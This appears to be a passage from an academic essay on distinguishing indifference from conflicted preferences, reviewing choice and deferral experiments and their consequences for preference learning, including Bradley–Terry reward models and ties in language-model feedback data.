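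Asking people to choose again doesn't help much in telling indifference from conflict. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision repeatedly, and that researchers often take this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. But an indifferent person has no reason to stick to her earlier answer, so she may switch as often as someone who is torn.

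Cailloux and Destercke point out that experimental psychologists sometimes avoid the problem and keep completeness by studying only what people choose, not how they judge the options. This can cause trouble when the choices are used to make a decision. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, imagines three residents voting on whether to plant trees or build a playground. Anna prefers trees, and Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each may name only one project, Basel and Cora might both happen to name the playground, which then wins even though nobody prefers it. Gerasimou suggests that if Basel and Cora were torn rather than indifferent, it might be better to postpone the vote and give them more information.

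Economists have therefore proposed tests that use more than a single choice between two options, such as choices from several menus, sequences of trades, or what people do when they are free not to choose.

### Patterns across menus

*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) argues that choices can reveal incomplete preferences if we relax a standard consistency condition, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Roughly, the axiom requires that if x is acceptable on one menu that includes y, then x is also acceptable on any other menu that includes x and on which y is acceptable. The test applies to a person who accepts every option that nothing else on the menu beats.

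Suppose the student can choose between law, law with a raise, and philosophy. She prefers law with the raise to law without it, but she doesn't prefer philosophy to law without the raise, or the reverse. The table shows which options she accepts if she ranks philosophy and law without the raise as equally good, and which she accepts if she is torn between philosophy and each law job.

| Menu | Law and philosophy level | Torn between philosophy and either law job |
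|---|---|---|
| Law, philosophy | Both | Both |
| Law, law with the raise | Law with the raise | Law with the raise |
| Law with the raise, philosophy | Law with the raise | Both |
| All three | Law with the raise | Law with the raise, philosophy |

When law and philosophy are the only options, she accepts both whether she is indifferent or torn, so only the menu of all three separates the two cases. If she is indifferent, she prefers the option with the raise to both law and philosophy, so she rejects them together. If she is torn, she rejects law but still accepts philosophy. Accepting both from the smaller menu but only one of them from the larger menu violates the axiom, and Eliaz and Ok take this as the sign of indecisiveness. She counts as indifferent between two options only if she always accepts both or rejects both when both are available.

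This test applies the small-improvement argument to choices, so it doesn't rely on the chooser reporting that she feels torn. But the observer must see every option she would accept, which ordinary choice data rarely show.

Gerasimou points out a further weakness, that the test can never establish indifference. Suppose the student always chooses both of two law firms or rejects both. She may be indifferent between them, or she may be unable to rank them and simply compare each of them in the same way with everything else, and her choices would be identical in either case. Eliaz and Ok rule out the second possibility with a condition called regularity: whenever neither of two options is at least as good as the other, some further option ranks strictly above or below one of them and is unranked against the other. According to *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016), this condition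 places no extra restriction on the choices, so adopting it is only a decision about how to label them.

The test also gives the wrong answer if people have a threshold of indifference. The earlier coffee drinker, for example, prefers the less sweet of two cups only if they are at least 100 steps apart. When choosing between the 61st and 121st cups, she accepts either. Once the first cup is also available, she rejects the 121st, which is 120 steps sweeter than the first, but still accepts the 61st. Eliaz and Ok's test therefore classifies her as indecisive between the 61st and 121st cups, although she is indifferent between them under the two-threshold rule.

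### Trades and money pumps

Mandler's test for indifference uses trades. In the version in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (Mandler, 2025), two alternatives are indifferent when exactly the same options are better than each of them and exactly the same options are worse. This is close to Halldén's positive sense of "equally good". Mandler shows that two alternatives are indifferent in this sense exactly when exchanging one for the other never turns a harmless sequence of trades into a harmful one.

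Such an exchange can harm the torn student. Suppose she has an offer of law with the raise. She has no preference between that and philosophy, so she agrees to swap. She also has no preference between philosophy and law without the raise, so she swaps again and has given up the raise for nothing. If she had been indifferent at each step in Mandler's sense, no such sequence could have left her worse off.

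Critics of incomplete preferences use the same sequence to argue that a rational person ought to rank every pair of options, since her preferences shouldn't let a trader take her money. A natural reply is that her preferences permit each swap but don't require it. She can follow a policy of never accepting something worse than an option she has already given up. After trading law with the raise for philosophy, she would refuse law without the raise and end up with a career no worse than the one she started with.

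Under this policy, her choice between philosophy and plain law depends on what she used to hold. Someone who thinks that only the available options should matter will find this irrational. It doesn't seem very damaging to me, since people ordinarily take account of what they gave up to get where they are. But an observer would mistake careful people like her for people with complete preferences, because after the first swap she acts exactly as if she preferred philosophy to law.

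Mandler's definition avoids this because it needs only her strict preferences, not an actual loss. The observer looks for a third option that is better than one of the pair but not better than the other, such as law with the raise. If the observer instead assigned equal utility to any two options she would swap in either direction, law would have to have the same utility with and without the raise. *Why Not Subagents?* describes the same problem using pizza toppings.

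Like the menu test, though, this test assumes that genuine indifference is transitive. The coffee drinker is also open to a money pump, so Mandler's definition groups her with the student who is torn. This is a serious limitation for measuring the two thresholds, because both tests detect gaps in a ranking but don't show whether a gap exists because too little is at stake or because a great deal is. Enlarging all the differences between the options in proportion could in principle separate the two cases, as the previous results on stakes showed.

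### Putting off the choice

Another approach is to let people decline to choose. Someone who would be happy with either option has no reason to wait, while someone who is torn may want to.

Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir gave the best-known demonstration in *Choice under Conflict* (1992). They asked people to imagine a shop with a one-day sale on CD players. Some could buy one popular model at a bargain price or wait and learn more about the various models. Others could also buy a better, more expensive model at a bargain price. More people chose to wait when there were two good models, but adding a plainly inferior model instead did not make waiting more common.

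This result is odd on the standard theory, because someone who would rather buy the popular model than wait should still buy something when a second model appears, since the first is still available. The result fits the two-threshold rule, at least informally. Price favours the cheaper model and quality favours the other, so there is substantial support on both sides, whereas nearly all the support favours the popular model over the inferior one. In *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (1997), Ravi Dhar similarly found that people were more likely to choose nothing when the options were close in attractiveness.

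However, closeness in attractiveness is closeness in κ, so any of the models with a fixed threshold on κ would also predict that people decline close choices. An experiment would have to hold κ constant and vary r to support a threshold on the *relative* balance.

In *Are preferences complete?* (2006), Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer had participants compare risky prospects with sure amounts of money, and let them postpone their commitment to a later session for a small fee. An indifferent person should not pay, because she could pick either option at once and keep the fee. They conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete". They also find that participants are still risk-averse overall after allowing for this incompleteness, so the standard finding of risk aversion doesn't come from forcing undecided people to answer.

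We can infer that someone who pays to wait is torn only if we assume that people who can't rank two options value keeping both open and that others don't. But someone with a complete ranking might also pay to wait, for the flexibility, if she expected her circumstances or tastes to change.

Some later experiments rule out part of this explanation by giving people no new information while they wait. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), participants faced 75 decisions about lotteries and could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer picked one decision at random to count for real. Anyone who had put off that decision had to make it then and lost 0.5 euros or pounds.

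A fee of this kind for deferring a decision averages less than a penny, because each decision has only a 1 in 75 chance of counting. Anyone who finds the comparison tiresome can skip it for that price, and will probably never have to make it. The experimenters accept that a participant may defer either because she has no most preferred lottery, which would be incompleteness, or merely because finding it takes too much thought.

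### Choosing several options at once

Gerasimou's own experiment let people accept more than one option to express indifference, or defer to express indecision. Between 2019 and 2021, 282 people took part at a laboratory in St Andrews. He excluded nine who always deferred or always accepted everything, which left 273.

The options were six pairs of £10 gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop and restaurants, all of which the participants could use in the town. Each participant saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs and could select as many as she liked. In the free-choice group, she could also answer "I'm not choosing now". One menu then counted for real, and her cash payment depended on what she had done there:

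- If she had accepted some of the options and now picked one of those, she received it and £2.40.
- If she now picked one that she had not accepted, she received it and only £1.20.
- If she had accepted everything, she received a random option from the menu and £2.40.
- If she had deferred, she picked an option and received £2.10.

An indifferent person loses nothing by accepting every option, while a person with a favourite risks getting something worse if she does. Someone who can't compare the options may pay 30p to defer the choice.

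Deferral gives a cleaner test than Eliaz and Ok's. Gerasimou considers a *dominant choice* model, in which people choose only if some option is at least as good as every other, and otherwise defer. Someone indifferent between law and philosophy would then accept either, while someone torn between them would defer. Replacing indifference with indecision would change what the person does, so the distinction no longer depends on a label. The test also handles the coffee drinker better, because on any menu of cups the least sweet is at least as good as all the others, so she never defers.

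Participants in the free-choice group deferred in 7.4% of decisions, and 51% of the group deferred at least once. To see whether the answers reflected stable preferences, Gerasimou compared each person's 50 decisions with three models: ordinary utility maximisation, undominated choice with incomplete preferences (the model that Eliaz and Ok use), and dominant choice with incomplete preferences. A partly correct prediction counted as a partial mistake. For example, if a model predicted that someone would accept a and b and she accepted only a, the mistake was one half. He treated a model as a good fit if its mistakes totalled at most 5 out of 50.

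| Best-fitting model | Forced choice (138 people) | Free choice (135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 44% | 22% |
| Undominated choice, incomplete preferences | 12% | 5% |
| Dominant choice, incomplete preferences | 0% | 27% |
| No good fit | 44% | 45% |

In the summary he published with the data in May 2026, Gerasimou reports similar results for both groups combined. The models fit about 55% of participants, 33% best as utility maximisers and 22% best as people with incomplete preferences. They did not come close to fitting any of the simulated participants who chose at random.

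Dominant choice fitted 37 people best. For 30 of them, the preferences that best explained their choices included both pairs they were indifferent between and pairs they could not compare. A model with a single category for "no preference" would have merged the two kinds of pair. Gerasimou describes this result as the first empirical documentation of the difference, and it is the best behavioural evidence so far that one person can be indifferent about some pairs and conflicted about others.

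The size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. Nobody in the forced-choice group could defer, so dominant choice could not fit them, and the share of people with incomplete preferences depends heavily on which answers the experimenter allows. Some participants who were torn but couldn't defer may also have accepted everything. The rate of accepting everything was 8.5% in the forced-choice group and 6.9% in the free-choice group, as one would expect if they had. The two groups also took part at different times, so differences between them might partly reflect who came to the laboratory.

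The instability of the classifications is more worrying. Gerasimou fitted the models separately to each person's first 25 and last 25 decisions. Of the 74 people in the free-choice group with a good fit, only 15 had the same best-fitting model in both halves and overall. Another 17 went from incomplete preferences in the first half to utility maximisation in the second. They may have been working out what they wanted as they chose, in which case their incompleteness was tentative in Sen's sense. Choices involving careers and family loyalties may be harder to settle with practice than choices between gift cards, but the experiment can't show that.

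### Did they defer to save effort?

A participant who deferred at one of Gerasimou's menus had a 1 in 50 chance of losing 30p, an average loss of 0.6p. Saving a few seconds of thought could easily be worth that.

The response times are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. With two options on the menu, people took about 6 seconds on average either to defer or to accept a single option. With four, they took 12.7 seconds to defer and 9 seconds to accept one. They also often had to scroll to reach the button for deferring, which was at the bottom of the list. People who wanted to finish quickly would have done better to tick the first option they saw. Those who deferred might still have tried to compare the options, found it hard and given up, and someone with a hidden ranking could do the same.

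Deferral was also more common on small menus, at 12% with two options, 7% with three and 4% with four. If people deferred because larger menus take more work, the rate should rise with menu size. The fall makes some sense on Gerasimou's model only if the added options often include one that is at least as good as everything else.

The consistency of people's choices gives some further evidence. In the free-choice group, 14 of the 69 people who deferred at least once made choices that fitted utility maximisation perfectly, leaving aside the menus where they deferred, compared with only 3 of the 66 who never deferred. Deferring leaves fewer decisions to compare, which makes consistency easier, but Gerasimou's simulations suggest that this explains little of the perfect consistency. People seem to have put off the choices on which they would otherwise have contradicted themselves.

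An earlier experiment, reported in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), points to the same conclusion. Among participants who deferred and whose choices were not fully rational, dominant choice with incomplete preferences explained most people's behaviour better than utility maximisation did. Deferral was also correlated with scores on a questionnaire about indecisiveness as a personality trait, which suggests that it depends on the person as well as the menu. Some people may have a high balance threshold in general, though a habit of avoiding decisions would produce the same correlation.

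Other motives are harder to exclude. People may decline to choose because none of the options is good enough, regardless of how the options compare. A person choosing which of two patients to save may have a clear view and still decline, because she doesn't want to be responsible for the other patient's death. Gerasimou cites Hitt's argument that the justices of the US Supreme Court, who are free to decline most cases, tend to avoid complex, many-sided disputes to keep their rulings consistent. They may well be torn over such cases, but they also have an institutional reason to decline them.

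Researchers could separate some of these motives by varying them one at a time. Making the answer private should reduce deferral that comes from fear of blame. Adding the same attractive feature to both options should reduce deferral by people who think neither is good enough, but it should leave any conflict unchanged because the gaps between the options stay the same.

### Leaving the choice to chance

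A person who can't rank two options might let a coin decide instead of deferring. An indifferent person might do the same, but they would differ in how much the options could change before they preferred to choose for themselves. Suppose a sure payment rises in small steps until it is better than an uncertain prospect. On the standard theory, a person is indifferent at no more than one amount. If she is willing to toss a coin over a range of amounts, her preferences may be incomplete.

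Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tested for incomplete preferences in experiments where participants could leave the decision to a random device. About half chose in a pattern that no model assuming both complete preferences and *Certainty Independence* can explain. Certainty Independence means that mixing two prospects with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, never changes which one a person prefers. They report that about half of the participants fit a generalisation of Bewley's model, and that neither mistakes, misjudged probabilities nor intransitive indifference can explain the pattern.

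The last of these is especially useful because it means the participants were not just like the coffee drinker. But the pattern rules out only the combination of the two assumptions. Someone with complete preferences could violate Certainty Independence because she likes randomising for its own sake. For instance, a coin toss between betting on red and betting on black protects her against an urn that contains hardly any red balls. Cettolin and Riedl therefore designed another experiment to investigate why participants made these choices.

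Even a clear finding of incompleteness here might reflect missing information about the odds rather than conflict. The gift cards are a better test of conflict because participants knew what each option offered.

Two further designs aim to measure the width of a person's range of indecision. Qiu (2019), in *Indecisiveness*, models people who try to complete their incomplete preferences, and develops a way to measure their indecision that gives them an incentive to answer truthfully. His experiment supports the model. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a plan to show people lists of lottery choices, let them defer some, and record the range over which they were unsure. They also planned to check whether the range depends on whether the outcomes are described as gains or losses.

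### Asking people directly

If people know whether they are torn, the simplest method is to ask them. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let participants report that they could not rank two monetary gambles. About 40% did so at least once, but not often. Participants were more inconsistent and reversed their preferences more when they were forced to choose. Gerasimou similarly found that 13% of the free-choice group made perfectly consistent choices, compared with 4% of the forced-choice group.

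Moral choices seem to produce more reports of indecision. Flanigan and Si note that when McElfresh and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, participants frequently used an explicit option for indecision if they had one. McElfresh and colleagues used five models to try to explain when participants would choose this option. Four were described earlier (Min-δ, Min-U, Max-U and Dom). In the fifth, Max-δ, a person declines to choose when the difference between the patients is large. This might describe someone who dislikes making a decision with large consequences, though it seems perverse as a theory of being torn.

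Comparing the fit of these models can show which features of a pair go with indecision, but not whether people distinguish indifference from conflict, because a single answer covers both. A participant who thinks two patients are equally deserving and one who agonises between a young drinker and an older parent would give the same reply. Even a very good fit for a model that starts from one utility per patient wouldn't settle whether people keep separate tallies.

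Rosas and colleagues (2019) asked participants directly about conflict in experiments on sacrificial dilemmas, in which one can save several people by harming one. Many participants reported feeling conflicted while making each judgment but still gave an answer, which is a reason to distinguish the feeling from the state that the rule calls conflict. With scores of 0.60 and 0.30 and both thresholds at 0.25, the rule gives a strict preference, but a person with that much support on the losing side could easily describe herself as conflicted. Her rating might depend on the smaller of the two scores, as Kaplan's index of ambivalence does, rather than on whether she has a preference.

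Flanigan and Si also looked for indecision in how people explain their answers. They coded 20 interviews and found at least one marker of indecision from 18 of the participants. Eight showed a marker on at least two of three questions. Forced answers would have hidden this, so the interviews support their claim that it is practical to let people report indecision. The numbers are small, though, and a marker of indecision is not necessarily a marker of conflict, because people also hesitate when the question is unclear or they have never thought about it.

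### Testing the thresholds directly

None of these studies scores the support on each side separately and then checks whether people's answers change where the two-threshold rule predicts. There is fairly good evidence that people sometimes cannot rank two options, and Gerasimou's results suggest that this is different from indifference. There is much less evidence that total support and relative balance are the quantities that matter, and none that the boundaries are a fixed amount and a fixed share.

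The kidney survey comes closest to having the right data. One could estimate a weight for each feature of the patients, calculate s+ and s− for every pair, and see whether r improves the prediction of indecision once κ is known. If it doesn't, Min-δ would be enough. Because the survey had only one answer for indecision, this analysis could locate the boundary of strict preference but not the boundary between indifference and conflict.

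Lists like those of Feldman and Zhou could test whether the conflict zone widens with the stakes. Suppose the support for philosophy is fixed at s, and we raise the law salary until the student stops preferring philosophy and then until she starts preferring law. Under the two-threshold rule, as long as total support stays above τ_r, she is in conflict while the support for law is between s/λ and λ × s. With τ_κ at 0.25, the predictions are:

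| Support for philosophy | Conflict begins | Conflict ends | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.108 | 0.30 | 0.192 |
| 0.36 | 0.216 | 0.60 | 0.384 |

Doubling the support for philosophy doubles the width. Under Min-δ with a threshold of δ, the width is 2δ in both rows. The difference is large enough that a researcher might detect it even with rough measurements, provided she can convert salaries into utility without using the answers she is trying to predict.

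Gerasimou's data might allow a cruder test without a new experiment. Each gift card appears in two of the six pairs, so some of the two-option menus have a card common to both options. A bookshop card that comes with both options gives no reason to pick one over the other, so total support should be lower on these menus than on those where all four cards differ. If the rule is right, people should then accept both options more often and defer less. The comparison would be weak, because at most six of the 15 menus share a card. It would also fail if people valued the cards in combination, for example because a second coffee card is worth less to someone who already has one.

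## Learning from people who may say they are torn

To build an automated rule that respects a person's preferences, an analyst has to work out how much weight the person gives each consideration, based on their answers. Usually, a program (the learner) uses a model of choice to calculate how probable those answers would be under each possible set of weights, then favours the weights that make the answers most probable.

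Suppose the student cares only about pay, where law is ahead by 0.8, and interest, where philosophy is ahead by 0.7. If her weight on pay is 0.4, the balance is 0.10 in favour of philosophy, and the Bradley–Terry model gives her a 27% chance of picking law at the noise level in Flanigan and Si's simulations. If her weight on pay is 0.6, the balance is 0.20 in favour of law and the chance is 88%. She is therefore more than three times as likely to pick law under the second weight as under the first.

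Developers of language models do much the same on a larger scale. They use people's choices between pairs of replies to train a *reward model*, which scores replies. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the standard version uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the difference between two scores into the probability that a person chooses one reply over the other, then fits the scores by maximum likelihood.

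### Bradley–Terry as the zero-threshold case

If both thresholds are zero, nobody is undecided, since any surplus of support determines the preference. Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly this case of their model, provided that what each consideration favours in one decision doesn't depend on the other decisions. Equal shares, for example, doesn't meet this condition, because what it favours for the first item depends on who gets the second.

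The proof works in both directions:

1. Start with a list of considerations that meet the condition, and score each option by its weighted sum of utilities. The difference between two scores is κ, so a Bradley–Terry model with these scores predicts the same answers.
2. Start with any Bradley–Terry scores, and treat the score as the person's only consideration. κ is again the difference between the scores, so the predictions are again the same.

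The same decision rule is also best under both descriptions, because a rule that picks the highest-scoring option in every case has the highest total score. This result doesn't depend on the shape of the noise, so it also holds for the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses a normal curve instead of Bradley–Terry's logistic one.

Anyone who fits a Bradley–Terry model to forced comparisons therefore assumes that people's considerations never depend on other decisions and that their thresholds are zero.

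### Answers with noise

With positive thresholds, a person has four possible answers. In Flanigan and Si's response model, she reports indifference whenever r is less than τ_r. Otherwise, her answer is random:

- Probability of x = h(κ − τ_κ × r)
- Probability of y = h(−κ − τ_κ × r)
- Probability of conflict = whatever remains

Here h(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−βt)), the logistic curve, and a larger β means less noise. The simulations use β = 10.

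Suppose a person's s+ is 0.4 and s− is 0.3, and both thresholds are 0.25. Then r is 0.7, κ is 0.1 and τ_κ × r is 0.175. The probability of x is h(−0.075), or about 32%, and the probability of y is h(−0.275), or about 6%. That leaves about 62% for conflict. With both thresholds at zero, the same person would pick x 73% of the time and y 27% of the time.

The boundary of indifference has no noise. With τ_r at 0.25, someone with total support of 0.24 always says that she doesn't care, and someone with 0.26 never does. Flanigan and Si chose a noiseless boundary because it was enough for their purposes, but it makes some answers unrealistically informative.

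### How each answer narrows the weights

It is easier to see what a learner gains from each kind of answer if we ignore the noise. Let p be the student's weight on pay, so that her weight on interest is 1 − p. If both thresholds are known to be 0.25, her answer about law and philosophy limits p as follows:

| Answer | Weight on pay |
|---|---|
| Prefers law | At least 0.59 |
| Torn | Between 0.34 and 0.59 |
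| Prefers philosophy | At most 0.34 |
| Doesn't care | Impossible, because total support is at least 0.7 |

If she had to choose, picking law would show only that p is at least 0.47, and picking philosophy only that p is at most 0.47. If she says instead that she is torn, p must lie in a range about half as wide as either of those.

Indifference can also put an upper limit on p, the weight she gives to pay. Suppose we ask her about two law firms that differ only in pay, by 0.5. If she had to choose and there were no noise, she would pick the better-paid firm whatever positive weight she gave to pay, so we would learn nothing about the size of p. But if she may say that she doesn't care, that answer means that 0.5 × p is below 0.25, so p is below 0.5. If she is also torn between the careers, p must be between 0.34 and 0.5.

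In general, r and κ are both weighted sums of known gaps, so each answer places linear constraints on the weights. If the answers are noisy, a preference or a report of conflict makes some weights less probable but does not rule them out.

### Estimating the thresholds

So far, the learner has been given both thresholds. Estimating τ_r as well adds little difficulty, because the condition for indifference, r < τ_r, is still linear when τ_r is unknown. The learner can therefore treat τ_r much like another weight.

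The balance threshold is harder because the rule multiplies it by r, which depends on the unknown weights. With a product of two unknowns, the average of two good explanations can be a bad one. Suppose that x is ahead by 1 on one consideration and y is ahead by 0.1 on another, that τ_r is 0.1, and that the person says she is torn. Two quite different people could give this answer:

- One puts a weight of 0.1 on the first consideration and has a τ_κ of 0.10. Her relative balance is about 0.05.
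- The other puts a weight of 0.9 on it and has a τ_κ of 0.99. Her relative balance is about 0.98.

Someone halfway between them would have a weight of 0.5 and a τ_κ of about 0.55. Her relative balance would be 0.82, so she would strictly prefer x.

This difficulty is computational, and it doesn't show that answers contain less information about τ_κ. For any fixed value of τ_κ, the constraints on the weights are linear again. Flanigan and Si therefore let their program choose τ_κ from ten evenly spaced values between 0 and 0.95, while τ_r can take any value from 0 to 1. In their simulations, a learner that estimated both thresholds found the weights almost as fast as one that was given the thresholds.

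### What happens when undecided people must choose

Suppose people answer as the noisy model describes, with both thresholds at 0.25, but an analyst fits a Bradley–Terry model. She might have forced undecided people to choose, in which case they may have tossed a coin, or she might have let them say they were undecided and then discarded those answers. The table shows the balance she would infer from a very large number of answers to each of the three pairs with a true balance of 0.10.

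| s+ and s− | Undecided people toss a coin | Analyst drops undecided answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.05 | 0 | No answers left |
| 0.22 and 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Coin tosses make the preference look weaker than it is, because they pull the answers towards an even split. Dropping the undecided answers makes the preference look stronger than it is, because people are more likely to give a clear answer when the noise favours the leading option. Both errors are larger for the pair with more at stake, so they distort the comparison between pairs as well as the overall strength of preference.

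Flanigan and Si used simulations to measure how much harm forced answers can do. In each simulation, a rule must choose one of five candidates, each described by five features with random values between 0 and 1. Each feature is a consideration, and the learner is given the features but not the weights. They drew 40 sets of true weights at random from a distribution that gives the most important feature at least 60% of the weight on average, so most of the simulated people care mainly about one or two features.

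In each round, the learner also selected its next question from 50 random pairs of candidates, choosing the pair whose answer was expected to be most informative. A pair is most informative when different plausible weights lead to confident but conflicting predictions.

Both thresholds were 0.25, and the learner assumed a Bradley–Terry model. Simulated people who were torn or indifferent picked an option by tossing a coin, following their most important consideration, or choosing the candidate more like themselves. Flanigan and Si measure the error in the weights by adding up the differences between the true and estimated weights, which gives at most 2. The error was between 14% and 24% of that maximum, but it was negligible when torn or indifferent people instead answered as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

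When people followed their most important consideration, the learner overestimated its weight in 38 of the 40 runs, by 0.13 on average. When people favoured candidates like themselves, the weights shifted towards their own features in 35 runs.

Errors in the weights matter less if the learned rule still picks good candidates. Flanigan and Si therefore also calculated the rule's *regret*, which is how much value it loses, measured by the person's true weights, compared with always choosing the best candidate. They express average regret as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and worst-case regret as a share of the largest possible gap.

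| How undecided people choose | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their top consideration | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favour candidates like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

A small example shows why the two columns differ so much. Suppose the true weights on two features are 0.6 and 0.4, and the learner estimates 0.7 and 0.3. Both sets of weights rank most pairs of candidates the same way. But if candidate A is ahead by 1 on the second feature and candidate B is ahead by 0.43 on the first, the learned rule picks B by 0.001, although A is better by 0.14 under the true weights. Few random pairs look like this, so they barely affect the average.

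Which column matters more depends on the use. If a charity distributes thousands of similar food parcels, an average loss of 1% or 2% is probably tolerable. But in kidney allocation, a low average loss doesn't help a patient who is passed over for a much less suitable candidate.

### Letting people report indecision

In a second set of simulations, Flanigan and Si let people say that they were indifferent or torn, and gave the learner a model that could use those answers. They compared it with two alternatives:

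- A forced comparison under ideal conditions, in which even undecided people answer exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.
- A learner that drops undecided answers and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the rest. The dropped questions still count towards the total number asked.

The weight errors below are on the scale from 0 to 2, with both thresholds at 0.4. The last two columns give average regret after only 25 questions, first with both thresholds at 0.4, then with both at 0.6.

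| Method | Weight error, 100 questions | Average regret, thresholds 0.4 | Average regret, thresholds 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecision reported and used | 0.014 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Ideal forced comparison | 0.16 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Undecided answers dropped | 0.34 | 1.8% | 5.4% |

The learner that used undecided answers got its weight error below 0.05 after about 25 questions. A real survey could ask that many, but a hundred would tire most people. The comparison with the second row is more striking because respondents in that condition don't distort their answers. The benefit must therefore come from the extra information in the undecided answers, not just from avoiding coin tosses and favouritism.

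The learner that dropped undecided answers did badly because it wasted questions and kept a biased set of answers. With biased answers, even a larger number may never lead to the right weights. With both thresholds at 0.6, the learner's weight error was still 0.62 after 100 questions.

The learner that used undecided answers also sought them out, but over most of the threshold values it asked a mixture of questions, some leading to clear answers and others to undecided ones. It also coped well without knowing the shape of the noise. When Flanigan and Si replaced the known logistic curve with a flexible one that the learner had to estimate, its speed barely changed, while both of the other methods became slower.

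Forced comparison did better only when both thresholds were at their highest value, 0.8, where an option needs 90% of the support to win and people are undecided about nearly everything. Flanigan and Si point out that the ideal forced comparison is also least believable here, because it assumes that people who are almost always undecided can still answer without bias.

### One undecided answer or two

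Flanigan and Si also tested a version with a single "undecided" answer that covers both indifference and conflict. It learned the weights at almost the same speed as the version with separate answers. This is useful for survey design, because one extra button is easier to explain than two.

A likely reason is that the learner can often infer whether an undecided person is indifferent or torn. She is presumably indifferent if the two candidates are nearly the same on every feature, and torn if each is much better than the other on some features. Once the learner has a fair estimate of the weights, being told which she is adds little.

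However, the learner that was given only one kind of undecided answer already knew both thresholds. Flanigan and Si tested threshold estimation only with separate answers for indifference and incomparability. A learner estimating both thresholds from one kind of undecided answer would have to infer where indifference ends and incomparability begins, and we don't know how much slower that would be.

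They also give reasons besides speed for keeping the two answers apart. When no consideration depends on other decisions, a person's attitude to one decision is the same as her attitude to two complete rules that differ only in that decision. For example, if she is torn about a pair of patients, she is equally torn about the two versions of the hospital's rule. A map of where she is indifferent and where she is torn therefore also shows her attitude to possible rules.

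Such a map would help a group agree on a rule. Suppose one member of a hospital committee is indifferent about a case that another member cares about. The committee can follow the second member, and the first loses nothing. If the first member is torn, the same decision goes against some of her strong reasons, and the committee should at least know that. Flanigan and Si add that a choice made under conflict may not carry the same moral authority as a clear judgment, even when the person names the same option.

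These reasons seem to me stronger than the argument from speed, since a single button would give the same speed. Two buttons still aren't strictly necessary if the learner can estimate the weights and thresholds well enough to infer the person's state. But the committee would then be relying on the model to infer that someone is torn, when it could have asked her.

### Why real gains may be smaller

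The simulated people are computer programs that report their own states correctly, apart from some well-behaved noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say they are undecided just to avoid the effort of deciding. They also note that the benefit may depend on the learner choosing its questions. A fixed or random list of questions might produce fewer undecided answers, or less useful ones.

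The noiseless boundary of indifference may also exaggerate the benefit. When people can report indifference separately, the learner can infer with certainty from every answer whether total support reaches τ_r, which it cannot do from forced answers. Errors from noisy answers usually shrink with the square root of the number of answers. At that rate, the forced learner would need about 130 times as many questions to reduce its weight error from 0.16 to 0.014. A gap this large suggests that the exact boundary accounts for some of the gain. Adding noise at that boundary would show how much, but the version with flexible noise left it exact.

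The same feature would make the method fragile with real people. Suppose the student is tired and says she doesn't care whether she goes into law or philosophy. Total support is at least 0.7 whatever her weight on pay, so if τ_r is known to be 0.25, her answer has zero probability under every set of weights. If the learner were estimating τ_r instead, it would infer a value above 0.7 and then misinterpret her other answers.

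With a single "undecided" answer, the learner would treat the same reply from a tired person as probable conflict and continue. The single answer may therefore be safer when people confuse indifference with conflict. A better solution is to assume that every answer, including a report of indifference, has a small chance of being wrong.

### Ties in preference data for language models

In an earlier paper, *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) replaced the Bradley–Terry model with Rao and Kupper's version, which allows ties. They prove that if people must choose between replies they see as tied, and do so at random, a Bradley–Terry learner underestimates the strength of people's preferences, even with unlimited data. With the tie parameter θ set to 5, the value that worked best in one of their tests, the learner would estimate a true score difference of 1 as 0.58.

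In their model, this error depends only on the size of the difference, so a stronger preference still looks stronger. Under the two-threshold rule, a stronger preference can look weaker. With coin tosses, a balance of 0.12 with total support of 0.80 looks like 0.06, while the pair with scores of 0.22 and 0.12 has a balance of only 0.10 but looks like 0.09.

Liu and colleagues also derive a correction for existing data that contains no ties. On a set of human comparisons published by Anthropic, it raised a small language model's accuracy in predicting people's choices from 53% to 60%. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained without it in 56% of decided comparisons according to one AI judge, and in 54% according to another.

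The study had no human data that included ties, which it names as its main limitation, so it used two language models to label ties instead. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, one model found 847 ties and the other found 3,553, so the labels depend heavily on the labeller. The models also had to answer yes or no when asked whether two replies were equally good. A judge who saw strong points on both sides but didn't think them equal would have had no accurate answer.

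Their examples of pairs with almost no difference in score show why a single kind of tie may not be enough. In one pair, the replies to a request for help with running hardly differ, since both ask what kind of running or programme the user wants. In another, the replies give quite different accounts of the themes of *Oliver Twist*, one as a list and the other as a paragraph about homelessness and poverty, and a reader might see good reasons for each. A model with one net score treats the two pairs alike.

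More recent work handles ties in several ways, most of which lose this information. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) discards them, which reduces 3,600 comparisons to 1,220. Its method compares answers on one quality at a time, in a fixed order, and the first quality on which they differ decides the preference. A tie therefore means that the answers match on every quality compared, so discarding it loses no evidence of conflict. But the method can't record conflict at all, because once one quality decides the preference, it ignores any later ones that favor the other answer.

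In *Ideation Arena* (2026), human experts compared research ideas written by language models and called 19% of pairs a tie on significance. The scoring protocol counts a tie as half a point, whether the expert thinks that neither idea matters or that both could be important for different reasons.

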